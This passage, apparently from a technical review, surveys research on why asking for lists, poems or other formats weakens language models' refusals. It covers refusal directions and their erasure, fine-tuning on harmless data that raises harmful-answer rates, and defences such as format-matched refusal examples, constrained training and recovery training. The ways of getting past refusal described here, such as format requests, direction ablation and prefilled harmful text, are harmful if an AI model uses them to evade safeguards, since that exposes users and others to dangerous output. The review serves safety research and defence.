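where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Erasing the direction at every layer made the models answer many harmful requests that they had refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In one example, Gemma 7B normally answered a request to list three health benefits of yoga with a neat numbered list. With the direction added, it declined and warned that yoga could be dangerous. A strong enough push toward refusal can therefore override a list request.

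Even these results suggested that other parts of the model contribute to refusal. With the direction erased, Llama-2-7B answered 79.9 percent of harmful test requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6 percent with its default one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later used optimization to search for more directions and found cones, which are sets of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal in any positive combination.

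Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions with missing information. Most pairs of directions in Gemma had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

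However, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. At the reported strengths, most directions made the models refuse over 90 percent of all requests, so differences between directions would be hard to detect.

The directions' effects differed more when they were erased. Erasing the direction calculated from general harmful requests suppressed refusals of similar requests, but on a shared test pool it turned only 2 to 14 percent of refusals into answers, depending on the model. Erasing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal turned 70 to 87 percent into answers. The mixed direction is still a single direction, so this supports part of the original claim. Joad and colleagues explain both results with a common core of internal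 features that all kinds of refusal use, and other features specific to particular kinds.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, also found that the two kinds of refusal have a large shared part. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one that a model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. The two refusal directions were most similar a quarter to half of the way through the network, where their similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. They differed mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. Layer 11 of Llama, where the forced letter had already lowered the similarity to the refusal direction, is in the range where their shared direction was strongest. That would mean the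 letter instruction affects the commitment to refuse, before the choice of wording, though the two studies used different prompts.

The choice of requests used to calculate the refusal direction matters a great deal when testing the effect of format. A direction calculated from plain questions may miss part of what makes a model refuse list requests. Comparing harmful list requests with harmless plain questions would produce a direction that partly represents lists. It is safer to calculate one direction from harmful and harmless plain requests and another from harmful and harmless list requests, then test how well erasing each one suppresses refusals in the other format.

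### Registering harm without refusing

A format could weaken refusal by preventing the model from detecting harm in a request, or by preventing detected harm from triggering a refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers a way to distinguish these cases. It compares activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn.

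At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that follow the request, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. The markers seem to contribute to refusal, since removing them made models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

To test whether the two signals have different effects, the paper took harmless requests and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at no. Yet the same push along the refusal direction makes a model refuse when the question is left out. The refusal direction therefore mostly controls whether the model declines, so a low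 similarity to it, as in the forced-letter study, does not mean that the model failed to detect the harm.

Some methods of getting past refusal weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, so the paper's detector reads the harmfulness signal directly. It correctly identified 75 percent of persuasive harmful requests to a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

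The same comparison would work for lists. A developer can choose harmful subjects for which the model refuses a plain request but answers a list request, and record the activations at both positions. If the list versions group with harmful requests at the first position but with answered requests at the second, the model has detected the harm but not refused. If they group with harmless requests at both, the list wording has kept the model from detecting the harm. The format words should come before the subject in half of the requests and after it in the other half, because otherwise every list request might end with a format word.

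## Tracing the weakness to training data

Measurements inside a model can show that a format request weakens refusal, but not how the model learned to react that way. The most direct evidence of how it learned this comes from experiments that change the training data. In most of these, researchers fine-tune a finished chat model on harmless examples and then count how many harmful requests it answers.

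### How a form becomes a sign of harmless content

In refusal training, a model learns whatever features of a request predict refusal in the examples. The subject is the best predictor, but the format can be one too. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 requests with these invented counts:

| Invented counts | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a list | 10 | 1,800 | 0.6% |
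| Does not ask for a list | 990 | 7,200 | 12.1% |

List requests make up 1 percent of the harmful requests and 20 percent of the harmless ones. If a model weighs the evidence by these frequencies, then for a list request

odds of harm = odds from the subject alone × P(list | harmful) / P(list | harmless)

The last factor is 0.01 / 0.20, or 1/20. The formula assumes that format and subject are otherwise unrelated. If the odds that a request is harmful are 10 to 1 based on its subject alone, asking for a list cuts them to 1 to 2, and the probability of harm falls from 91 to 33 percent. For a blunt request with odds of 10,000 to 1, asking for a list still leaves odds of 500 to 1, which would fit the near-total refusal of the blunt requests in XSTest.

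In the earlier algebra, this effect appears as a weaker push toward refusal on list requests, which already have low prior odds of being refused.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues showed in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) that models learn such links even for patterns much subtler than "create a list". They studied templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. The template of "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb form. A model given "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense sentence with the same template, still answered "France".

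To test this in a controlled setting, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 synthetic examples about pairs such as a place and its country. Each subject area had its own sentence template. The templates indicated only that the two things were related, so the wording gave no other clue to the subject. The researchers then had the models complete pairs using templates from the same subject area or from a different one.

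| Accuracy of the instruction-tuned models | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wording, same subject area | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Trained wording from another subject area | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Opposite meaning, same template and area | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Random words, same template and area | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase with a new template, same area | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

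Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the template came from another subject area, while reversing the sentence's meaning made almost no difference. But the models were usually wrong when the right template contained random words. They therefore used the template as evidence but still relied partly on the words, so the answer to the nonsense question about Paris is not typical.

Shaib and colleagues then tested refusal with 1,000 harmful requests. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40 percent of them. When the researchers added phrases modeled on a part of the model's instruction data that contained no refusals, the refusal rate fell in nine of ten variations, to as low as 2.5 percent.

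Phrases modeled on mathematics data gave a different result, making refusals rarer in two of the ten variations and more common in the other eight, with a refusal rate of 78.5 percent in one. If the model had treated every template from harmless data as a sign of harmlessness, it would have refused less often in those eight as well. The added phrases also introduced a second task, which may have confused the model. The test measured only how often the model refused, not whether its other answers were harmful.

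### Format words in OLMo's instruction data

Xiao and colleagues looked for a similar link in real training data. For each harmful request in their test of 36 models, they counted how often the two-word sequences in the format words appeared in the instruction data for the OLMo models. The sequences were significantly more common in this data when the format words had raised the harmful-answer rate than when the request had still failed to get a harmful answer.

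This fits the idea that harmless training examples make a format look safe, but it has other explanations. Sequences such as "write a" are common in instructions everywhere, including on the web pages used in pretraining. The count also doesn't separate refused examples from answered ones, and the invented table depends on that comparison. Xiao and colleagues could not repeat the analysis for most other model families because the developers do not publish their training data.

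### Rewriting harmless answers as lists

The closest direct test of a default format comes from *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, after filtering out harmful and safety-related material. They then repeated the fine-tuning with the same answers rewritten as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start.

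After each run, the researchers gave the model 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench. GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table includes their other tests with 100 examples.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful-answer rate | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | |
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Random examples, answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |
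| Alpaca examples that ask for lists | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Alpaca mathematics examples | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 41.0% | 17.5 |

Rewriting the answers raised the rate more than fourfold, although the paper's text says it "doubled". That word may refer to the average score, which roughly doubled from 1.6 to 3.4.

The training requests were selected at random, so most of them probably did not ask for a list. The model still learned to write lists, and its refusals weakened. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a default format, but imperfectly, because some AdvBench instructions ask for a tutorial or step-by-step instructions, which can prompt a list. A cleaner test would have used harmful requests that did not mention a format.

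The rewritten lists also did more damage than the genuine ones (55.5 versus 39.4 percent). One possible reason is that a model learns from the genuine examples to write a list when the user asks for one, but learns from the rewritten ones to write a list whatever the user asks. The two sets contained different requests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Later chat models have the same general weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the harmful-answer rate of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model to 75.4 percent. Another version went from answering none of the harmful requests to answering 59.6 percent. For Llama-3-8B, He and colleagues had measured only 25.9 percent after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. Rates from different papers are not comparable because they depend heavily on training settings and scoring.

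### Why harmless lists can act like harmful examples

Luxi He and colleagues looked for harmless training examples that would change a model in much the same way as harmful ones. They had not set out to study lists, but many of the examples they found were lists or mathematics problems.

Their main measure compares gradients. The gradient of a training example shows how its loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, and training uses it to decide how to adjust them. If two examples call for similar adjustments, training on one also reduces the loss on the other. For a single small training step on example A,

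drop in loss on example B ≈ learning rate × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case, training on a harmless example A makes a harmful answer B more likely, even if the two are about different subjects.

He et al. conjecture that training on harmless lists makes a model less likely to begin with "I cannot", because a list of ways to stay motivated and a set of harmful instructions might both begin with "1." Training on answers to mathematics problems could have the same effect, since they often begin with a number or a calculation. This explanation would fit shallow alignment.

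The gradients of list examples had an average similarity of 0.05 to those of harmful examples, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random examples. These values are small, but gradients have billions of components, and the average for random examples varied by only about 0.003 between samples. However, similarity does not reliably rank formats by the damage they do. GSM8K produced about the same harmful-answer rate as the lists, despite being much less similar to the harmful examples.

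### Training in one style and testing in another

Xiao and colleagues varied the format of both the training examples and the harmful test requests. They took 1,000 Alpaca instructions, leaving out any about lists or poems, and reduced each to its core. They added words asking for a list or a poem, either before or after the core. GPT-4o wrote a new answer to every version.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of the four styled sets and on the original instructions, whose wording was more varied. They prepared three mixtures of each of the five sets, replacing none, half or all of the examples with versions that had no format words. They tested every model on the harmful subjects from their 36-model comparison, in all six wordings, and averaged the results of three runs.

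Fine-tuning raised the harmful-answer rate for every combination of training and test style. The rise was sharpest when the training and test styles matched, so a model trained on poems became especially likely to answer harmful requests for poems. Training on lists caused the largest overall rise because it also weakened refusal of requests in other styles. Training on the original, varied instructions caused the smallest rise. Placing the format words first or last made little difference.

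The matched rise became prominent soon after the first checkpoint, when the model had seen about 400 examples. At 128 examples per update, its weights had been updated only about three times.

Mixing in more examples without format words largely prevented the matched rise. Because the total stayed at 1,000, this also reduced the number of styled examples. The experiment therefore can't show whether adding unstyled examples protected the model or whether removing styled ones did. The difference matters to a developer who plans to add unstyled examples to an existing set, since all the styled examples would remain.

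After training on one standard list phrase, the model also gave more harmful answers when Xiao and colleagues worded the list request differently. The weakness was therefore linked to the request for a list and not just to its exact words, so searching a dataset for a single phrase would miss much of the relevant material.

In a larger experiment, three models were fine-tuned on 10,000 examples in each of six formats. The table shows how many percentage points the harmful-answer rate rose on requests in the training format when the training set contained no safety examples.

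| Format | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 26.9 | 28.0 | 7.5 |
| Poem | 29.1 | 39.4 | 28.2 |
| News story | 39.7 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| Legal document | 70.5 | 56.7 | 43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | 13.2 | 16.0 |
| Code | 11.4 | 36.0 | 2.9 |

Legal documents caused the largest rise in all three models, and lists did not stand out. Some models already answered many harmful requests in Shakespearean English, which left less room for a rise.

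Formats other than lists also affect requests in other styles. Training Llama-3.1-8B on legal documents raised its harmful-answer rate on the original harmful requests by 52.3 points, while training it on news stories raised the rate by 0.8. The smaller experiment compared lists only with poems and varied instructions, so it does not show that lists are the most damaging format in general.

### When itemized answers kept models safe

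Training on itemized answers does not always weaken refusal. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on medical, Python and science datasets of roughly 18,000 to 26,000 examples each. They then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite the answers in Markdown, a markup for headings, bold type and lists, and trained the models again on those. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to 5,000 plain harmful questions, first for training on the original answers and then for training on the rewritten ones.

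| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Medical | 15.3% → 4.5% | 41.2% → 37.7% | 11.1% → 6.3% |
| Python | 4.3% → 2.7% | 29.8% → 21.3% | 3.2% → 5.7% |
| Science | 3.7% → 1.5% | 46.7% → 12.2% | 5.6% → 5.3% |

The rewritten answers gave a lower rate in eight of the nine comparisons, and in all nine on a second set of 5,000 questions with added text designed to get past refusals. Still, Mistral remained far less safe after training on the rewritten medical answers than before any fine-tuning. Li and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

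The rewriting changed more than the format. In one example, it expanded a single sentence on the types of a lung cancer into a long overview with material not in the original. A chat model closely related to one of the three under test wrote the new answers. The sample answers that guided the rewriting also began with at least a sentence of prose before the first item, whereas He and colleagues put "1." at the very start.

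A fourth dataset, CRAFTSG, contains GPT-4's answers about Singapore, most of them already written as lists. Here Li and colleagues did the reverse and turned the lists into prose. The harmful-answer rate hardly changed for Llama-3 and Qwen2 and rose by about 2 points for Mistral.

About 15 percent of the CRAFTSG answers included a statement such as "as an AI", usually followed by an admission that the model could not supply something. When the researchers removed these statements from the prose version, the rate rose to 39.3 percent for Llama-3, 38.0 percent for Mistral and 5.8 percent for Qwen2. They did not remove them from the itemized version, so it is unclear whether lists alone would have kept the models safe. These statements resemble refusals, and training on them may have had about the same effect as adding safety examples.

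### Whether distance from the model's own style matters more

Li and colleagues attribute their results to how closely the training answers resemble what chat models already write. Developers train many models on text from earlier models, and that text tends to be detailed, itemized Markdown. Answers in that style gave a lower loss. For Llama-3, rewriting the medical answers in that style cut the final training loss from 1.23 to 0.55, while turning the CRAFTSG lists into prose raised it from 0.97 to 1.15.

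This suggests that lists may be harmful only when they differ from the model's own answers, which would reconcile the two sets of results. The bare lists in the Alpaca experiment were probably unlike what Llama-2-7B-Chat would have written, since a chat model usually introduces a list with a sentence. The explanation is also plausible because a token changes the model less during training when the model already gives it a high probability.

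Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested the effect of distance more directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the questions from Alpaca and from Dolly, another public instruction set, paired with either the datasets' answers or answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers harmed the model's safety far less with both sets of questions. With the Dolly questions, it made the model slightly safer after one pass through the data, though further passes reversed this.

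Since the training procedure was the same, the damage must have come mostly from what was new in the answers. But the model's own answers also differ from the others in content, length and caution. The experiment therefore supports the idea that distance from the model's own answers matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of format.

Okuda and Tsuruoka (2026) isolated the effect of format in *ファインチューニングにおける学習データの形式情報が LLM の安全性に与える影響*, a Japanese paper on how the format of fine-tuning data affects safety. They used 1,425 how-to texts as answers. A program converted each text from prose into two other formats, a list with a hyphen before every sentence and JSON, a structured data format. The requests and the sentences stayed the same. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version and tested the resulting models on 1,320 harmful instructions.

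| Format of the training answers | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Prose | 45.1% |
| List | 61.2% |
| JSON | 72.0% |

List structure therefore added about 16 points, and JSON about 27. Prose alone had added 39 points, so most of the damage from the list version did not depend on the list format. Some of that damage may come from the subject matter, since every example taught the model to explain a procedure.

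Okuda and Tsuruoka then tried to keep the format out of the model's weights. Their method, ProMoT, first freezes the model and trains a short series of adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, which goes in front of each request. The soft prompt picks up what the answers have in common, including their format. A second stage trains the weights with the soft prompt in place. Because the soft prompt already supplies the format, the weights should learn less of it. The soft prompt is removed before people use the model.

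With this method, training on prose gave a harmful-answer rate of 8.8 percent instead of 45.1 percent. The model also learned less of the task, which may explain why it was safer. At a higher learning rate, its answers were closer in meaning to the reference answers than the ordinarily trained model's were, yet its harmful-answer rate was only 13.2 percent. At the highest learning rate, the harmful-answer rate reached 56.5 percent. The results suggest that learning the form of the answers causes much of the damage, but "form" includes word choice and length as well as layout.

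The JSON result conflicts with part of the explanation in *Picky LLMs*. JSON had the lowest loss at the end of training but did the most damage. A model can easily predict a rigid format once it has learned it, however unfamiliar the format was at first. A test of distance should therefore use the loss before the first training step, but both papers base their explanations on losses from later in training.

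Fine-tuning data that is more familiar to a model is not always safer. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning data weakened safety more when its internal representations were similar to those of the model's original alignment data. This finding and the earlier one about distance can both be true, because this one concerns similarity to the alignment data, not to the model's style of answering.

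Distance also can't explain why the effect in Xiao and colleagues' grid was strongest when the training and test styles matched. If training on an unfamiliar style damaged refusal in general, a model trained on poems would become about equally less likely to refuse harmful requests in any format. The stronger effect for matching styles requires the model to have learned a link between a requested format and answering.

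A third possibility is that the damage comes from training answers that all begin with the same token. Many of the rewritten Alpaca answers began with "1.", the Japanese lists with a hyphen and the JSON answers with a bracket, while the Markdown answers in *Picky LLMs* began in more varied ways. To separate this effect from that of distance, a researcher could have a model write its own lists, each with an introductory sentence, and then delete that sentence from half of them. If the deletion alone weakened refusal, the opening would be the cause.

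### Auditing a fine-tuning set

An audit can begin with the kind of counts shown in the invented table. For each format, the developer counts the refused harmful requests and the answered harmless ones, then divides the format's share of the refused requests by its share of the answered ones. A ratio far below 1 is a warning, because it means the format is much rarer among the refused requests. The counts should cover both the format the request asks for and the format of the answer, since a format the model uses by default appears only in the answers.

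Small counts make the ratio imprecise. With 10 harmful list requests, the 95 percent interval for the underlying count runs from about 5 to 18, so the ratio of 1/20 could be anywhere from about 1/42 to 1/11. If a set contains no refusals, the ratio is zero for every format and can't be used to compare them. In that case, the developer can check what share of the set uses a single format and how many answers begin with the same token.

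Counting named formats such as lists will miss less obvious patterns. Shaib and colleagues extract common part-of-speech templates automatically, and their method can show whether a template occurs only in parts of the data that contain no refusals. A template can matter without being frequent. The two in their first refusal example occurred only 87 and 54 times, each in its own part of the data.

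They also propose a test for finished models. It counts a wording as familiar if the model answers correctly with it, then compares accuracy on close variants of familiar and unfamiliar wordings. On a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 0.85 for variants of familiar wordings and 0.48 for variants of unfamiliar ones. But variants of a wording that worked would tend to do better than variants of one that failed even if the model had learned no link between wording and subject. A developer who has the training data should instead define familiar wordings by how often they appear in it.

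Automatic quality filters are a poor substitute for these checks. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors cannot catch examples that are harmless in themselves, and instead scores how much individual examples degrade safety. Reward models are also unreliable here. Of the five that Li and colleagues tested, one gave a lower score to 86 percent of the rewritten medical answers, and another gave a higher score to 92 percent of them. Yet training on these answers was safer for all three chat models.

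The most informative check is a trial run. The developer puts a sample of the fine-tuning set into two or more formats, keeping the content the same, and trains a copy of the model on each version. Testing each copy on paired plain and list requests then shows whether refusal has weakened in general or only for the matching format. Measuring the model's loss on each version before training would also show which is furthest from its own style.

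Each version needs several runs because results vary with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data with five seeds and got harmful-answer rates from 73 to 82 percent in the most variable case. If results vary as much as they did for the random Alpaca examples, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, detecting a 9-point difference takes about 15 runs of each version, while a 20-point difference takes only a handful.

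If the audit finds a problem, the developer can reduce the share of the dominant format or replace the answers with ones the model wrote itself. Replacing the answers would defeat the purpose if the aim was to teach a new style or new facts. If the refusal examples contain no list requests, neither change will add them.

### Pretraining or later training

All of these experiments changed only fine-tuning data. They show that fine-tuning can create or worsen the weakness, sometimes with 100 examples, but they don't show how much of it was there before. He et al. suggest that their method could also search pretraining data for harmful effects, but they did not try it.

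The speed of the change suggests that pretraining plays a role. Three updates are very unlikely to teach a model how to write a list or give it dangerous knowledge. The model must already have had both, and fine-tuning probably changed only when it used them. The number of lists in the pretraining data may not matter, though, since even a small share of a very large corpus may be enough to teach the format.

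Pretraining does not keep a model from learning new false links either. Shaib and colleagues ran their synthetic experiment on base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2, which had already learned from trillions of tokens of varied text, and both versions came to rely on the templates.

Format inflation is hard to measure in a base model because base models rarely refuse requests in any format. A researcher could instead compare how likely the base model is to open with a refusal after plain requests and after list requests, then track both probabilities through the later checkpoints that OLMo's developers publish. If the gap is already wide in the base model, pretraining contributes to the low prior odds of refusing a list request. Testing whether the share of lists in the corpus matters would require pretraining small models on different amounts of list text, giving them identical refusal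 training and comparing their format inflation.

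## Training refusals that hold across formats and checking the result

A developer who finds that fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals in some format can usually repeat the fine-tuning, but seldom the pretraining. The easiest change is to add some refusals to the fine-tuning data. The developer can also limit what the training alters, teach the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, or change the software that imposes the format. Extra refusal training can make a model reject harmless requests, so the final check has to test for those rejections as well as for harmful answers.

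### Refusals in the format of the fine-tuning data

Xiao and colleagues call their remedy SafeStyle. They mix 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into 10,000 ordinary examples, and they give the harmful requests the same format words as the ordinary ones. If the ordinary requests begin with "Create a list to", so do the harmful ones. The refusals come from an existing safety dataset and make up only 0.5 percent of the training data, so the method adds very little extra work.

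The relevant comparison is with 50 safety examples in their original, varied wording. The table shows the percentage-point change in the harmful-answer rate during fine-tuning, on harmful requests in the training format.

| Training format and model | No defense | Varied safety examples | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, Qwen2.5-3B | +26.9 | +4.4 | −0.7 |
| Lists, Llama-3.1-8B | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
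| Lists, Gemma-3-12B | +7.5 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Poems, Qwen2.5-3B | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Poems, Llama-3.1-8B | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Poems, Gemma-3-12B | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |
| Legal documents, Qwen2.5-3B | +70.5 | +44.5 | −6.4 |
| Legal documents, Llama-3.1-8B | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Legal documents, Gemma-3-12B | +43.7 | +5.8 | −4.7 |

For lists, almost any refusal examples would have worked. Varied examples brought Llama and Gemma below their starting rates of harmful answers, and matching the format improved Llama's result by only 0.4 points. When Qwen3Guard judged the same Llama answers instead of GPT-4o, varied and format-matched examples gave identical results. Refusals with no format words also lowered the rate after list training. For poems and legal documents, however, matching the format made a difference of 10 to 51 points.

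The added refusals can also repair weaknesses that a model had before fine-tuning. Qwen and Llama had answered many harmful requests in Shakespearean English, and SafeStyle training in that style cut their rates of harmful answers by 50.5 and 34.0 points. In the list experiment, adding more than 50 refusals reduced harmful answers further, but the models then followed the format less well.

Xiao and colleagues found that SafeStyle did better than three other defenses: adding a safety instruction when people use the model, freezing the layers most involved in safety, and rewriting the safety examples to resemble the fine-tuning data. The last seems similar to SafeStyle, but after training on poems, Llama's rate rose by 22.4 points with the rewritten examples, more than with the unaltered ones. The format words may therefore matter more than a general resemblance to the fine-tuning data.

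Real fine-tuning sets mix many formats, so Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the format words from them, sampled ten common two-word sequences from those words, and had GPT-4o work one or more into each of the 50 safety examples. This method beat the varied examples by less than 1 point in all three models on Dolly, which has 15,000 examples, and by 1.2 to 5.8 points on Alpaca. The published results don't show how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

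### Whether the repair carries over to other formats

Xiao and colleagues also report that SafeStyle works on formats absent from training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on either news stories or legal documents and averaged the change in harmful-answer rate over six formats. After training on legal documents, the average change was −1.5 points with SafeStyle and −0.9 with varied safety examples. After training on news stories, the figures were −1.6 and −1.0.

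The six formats include the one used in training, so these averages don't isolate the unseen formats. Subtracting the trained format's result, taken from the main experiment, gives a rough estimate for the other five. When the model is trained on legal documents with SafeStyle, the six changes total −9.0 points. Legal documents account for −8.6 of that, leaving an average of about −0.1 points for each unseen format. With varied safety examples, the average is −3.0. When the training format is news stories, the estimates are −0.3 with SafeStyle and −2.1 with varied examples. Varied refusals may therefore carry over to new formats better than matched ones.

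This estimate assumes that both sets of results describe the same models, which is doubtful. It also implies that training on news stories with no defense made Llama about 5 points safer in the other five formats, but in the smaller experiments fine-tuning raised the rate in every format tested. The evidence for SafeStyle is good for the formats a developer trains on, but not for other formats. A cautious developer could include both matched and varied refusals, since another 50 examples add very little to training.

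### Limiting changes to the first words

SafeStyle requires the developer to know which formats the data contain. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data may not know this, or may not trust the data. Qi and colleagues proposed a training objective that needs no added refusals. It restricts how far fine-tuning can move the first few tokens of the answer, where refusal training has most of its effect:

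loss = −sum over positions t of (2 / βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log[new(yₜ) / old(yₜ)])

Here new(yₜ) is the probability that the model in training gives to the desired token at position t, old(yₜ) is the probability that the original model gives to it, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The effect is easier to see in the size of the corrections. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this objective multiplies the correction at each token by

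weight = 2 / (1 + [new(yₜ) / old(yₜ)]^βₜ)

At the start of training the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1, so the model learns as usual. The weight falls as the desired token becomes more likely than it was originally. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is 0.48 for the first token, 0.02 for the next four and 0.89 for the rest. The model can therefore keep learning the body of an answer after its opening has almost stopped changing.

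With Llama-2-7B-Chat, this constraint largely prevented the damage from harmless fine-tuning. Training on dialogue summaries raised the harmful-answer rate from 1.5 to 23.4 percent with the ordinary loss, but only to 3.2 percent with the constraint. After training on database queries, the rates were 15.4 and 3.2 percent. The models learned these tasks nearly as well with the constraint, though the score on mathematics problems fell from 41.7 to 37.4 percent. The constraint also limited the damage from deliberately harmful fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples, the harmful-answer rate was 88.9 percent with the ordinary loss and 4.6 percent with the constraint.

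A model cannot learn a format that starts with "1." if training may hardly change its first words. Xiao and colleagues included the constraint in their comparison and measured how often GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to reference answers on harmless requests in the trained format. Averaged over three models and six formats, ordinary fine-tuning raised this win rate by 8.7 points, SafeStyle by 8.2 and the constraint by 5.0. For Qwen and legal documents, the gain was 29.1 points without the constraint and 11.5 with it. Gemma became worse at news stories and legal documents than before training.

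The constraint also preserves the original model's weaknesses. With it, Qwen and Llama answered harmful requests in Shakespearean English at almost the same rates as before, while SafeStyle cut those rates sharply. In most other cases, the harmful-answer rate fell or stayed within 3 points of its starting value. The exception was Gemma's rate in Shakespearean English, which rose by 26.7 points with the constraint and 16.0 without it. The constraint therefore suits tasks such as summarizing, where the content matters more than the opening, and models that already refuse well in the relevant format.

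### Training a model to turn back

Both remedies described so far protect the beginning of the answer. If a format gets the model past that point, the rest of a harmful list may follow. Qi and colleagues addressed this with recovery examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off after k tokens and a refusal follows. The model learns only from the refusal. They set k to zero in half the cases, which gives an ordinary refusal, and drew it uniformly at random from 1 to 100 in the others.

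They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests of this kind together with harmless requests, for which the desired answers were the model's own:

loss = 0.2 × (loss on refusals) + 0.8 × (loss on the model's own harmless answers)

The second term discourages the model from changing how it answers harmless requests. The result was tested by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer and counting how often the model continued with harmful content.

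| Harmful tokens supplied | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped when nobody supplied an opening. Qi and colleagues sampled answers under many different settings and got harmful answers to 54.9 percent of the requests before the training and 11.3 percent after it. The model became slightly less useful, with its win rate on general instructions falling from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. Fine-tuning the retrained model on harmful data still made it unsafe.

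In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested recovery training with longer stretches of harmful text. After 500 tokens of such text, a version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way refused to continue in 47 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the test set, while the original model almost never refused. The protection weakened as the harmful text grew longer. General caution does not explain the refusals, since the retrained model refused 12.8 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 14.0 percent for the original.

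These results matter for lists because ten items of a sentence or two each easily exceed 100 tokens. Recovery examples with a limit of 100 tokens would teach the model to stop only during the first few items. A developer could instead draw the breaking point from the whole length of the answer and place many of the breaks between items, though neither study tested this. The method also requires a harmful answer for every recovery example, and some developers will not want to produce or store them.

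Zhang, Estornell and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no retraining. Every 100 tokens, the software copies the unfinished answer, inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these new tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95 percent of the time when supplied with 500 tokens of harmful text. Without it, the model refused less than 25 percent of the time after only 100 tokens.

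### Room to decline inside a required structure

Even a well-trained model cannot refuse properly if the software leaves no place for a refusal. Many programs that call a language model require its answer to follow a schema, which specifies the answer's fields and the type of data in each. The software can enforce the schema by blocking every token that would break it. If the schema allows only a list of text items, the model can refuse only by writing its refusal as an item, which the program will probably treat as data.

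The large developers solve this by letting a refusal bypass the schema. When OpenAI released its version of the feature, its announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, stated that models could still refuse unsafe requests. OpenAI's current guide for programmers, *Structured Outputs*, says that a refusal need not follow the schema, so the response carries it in a separate field named "refusal". A program should check that field before reading the data.

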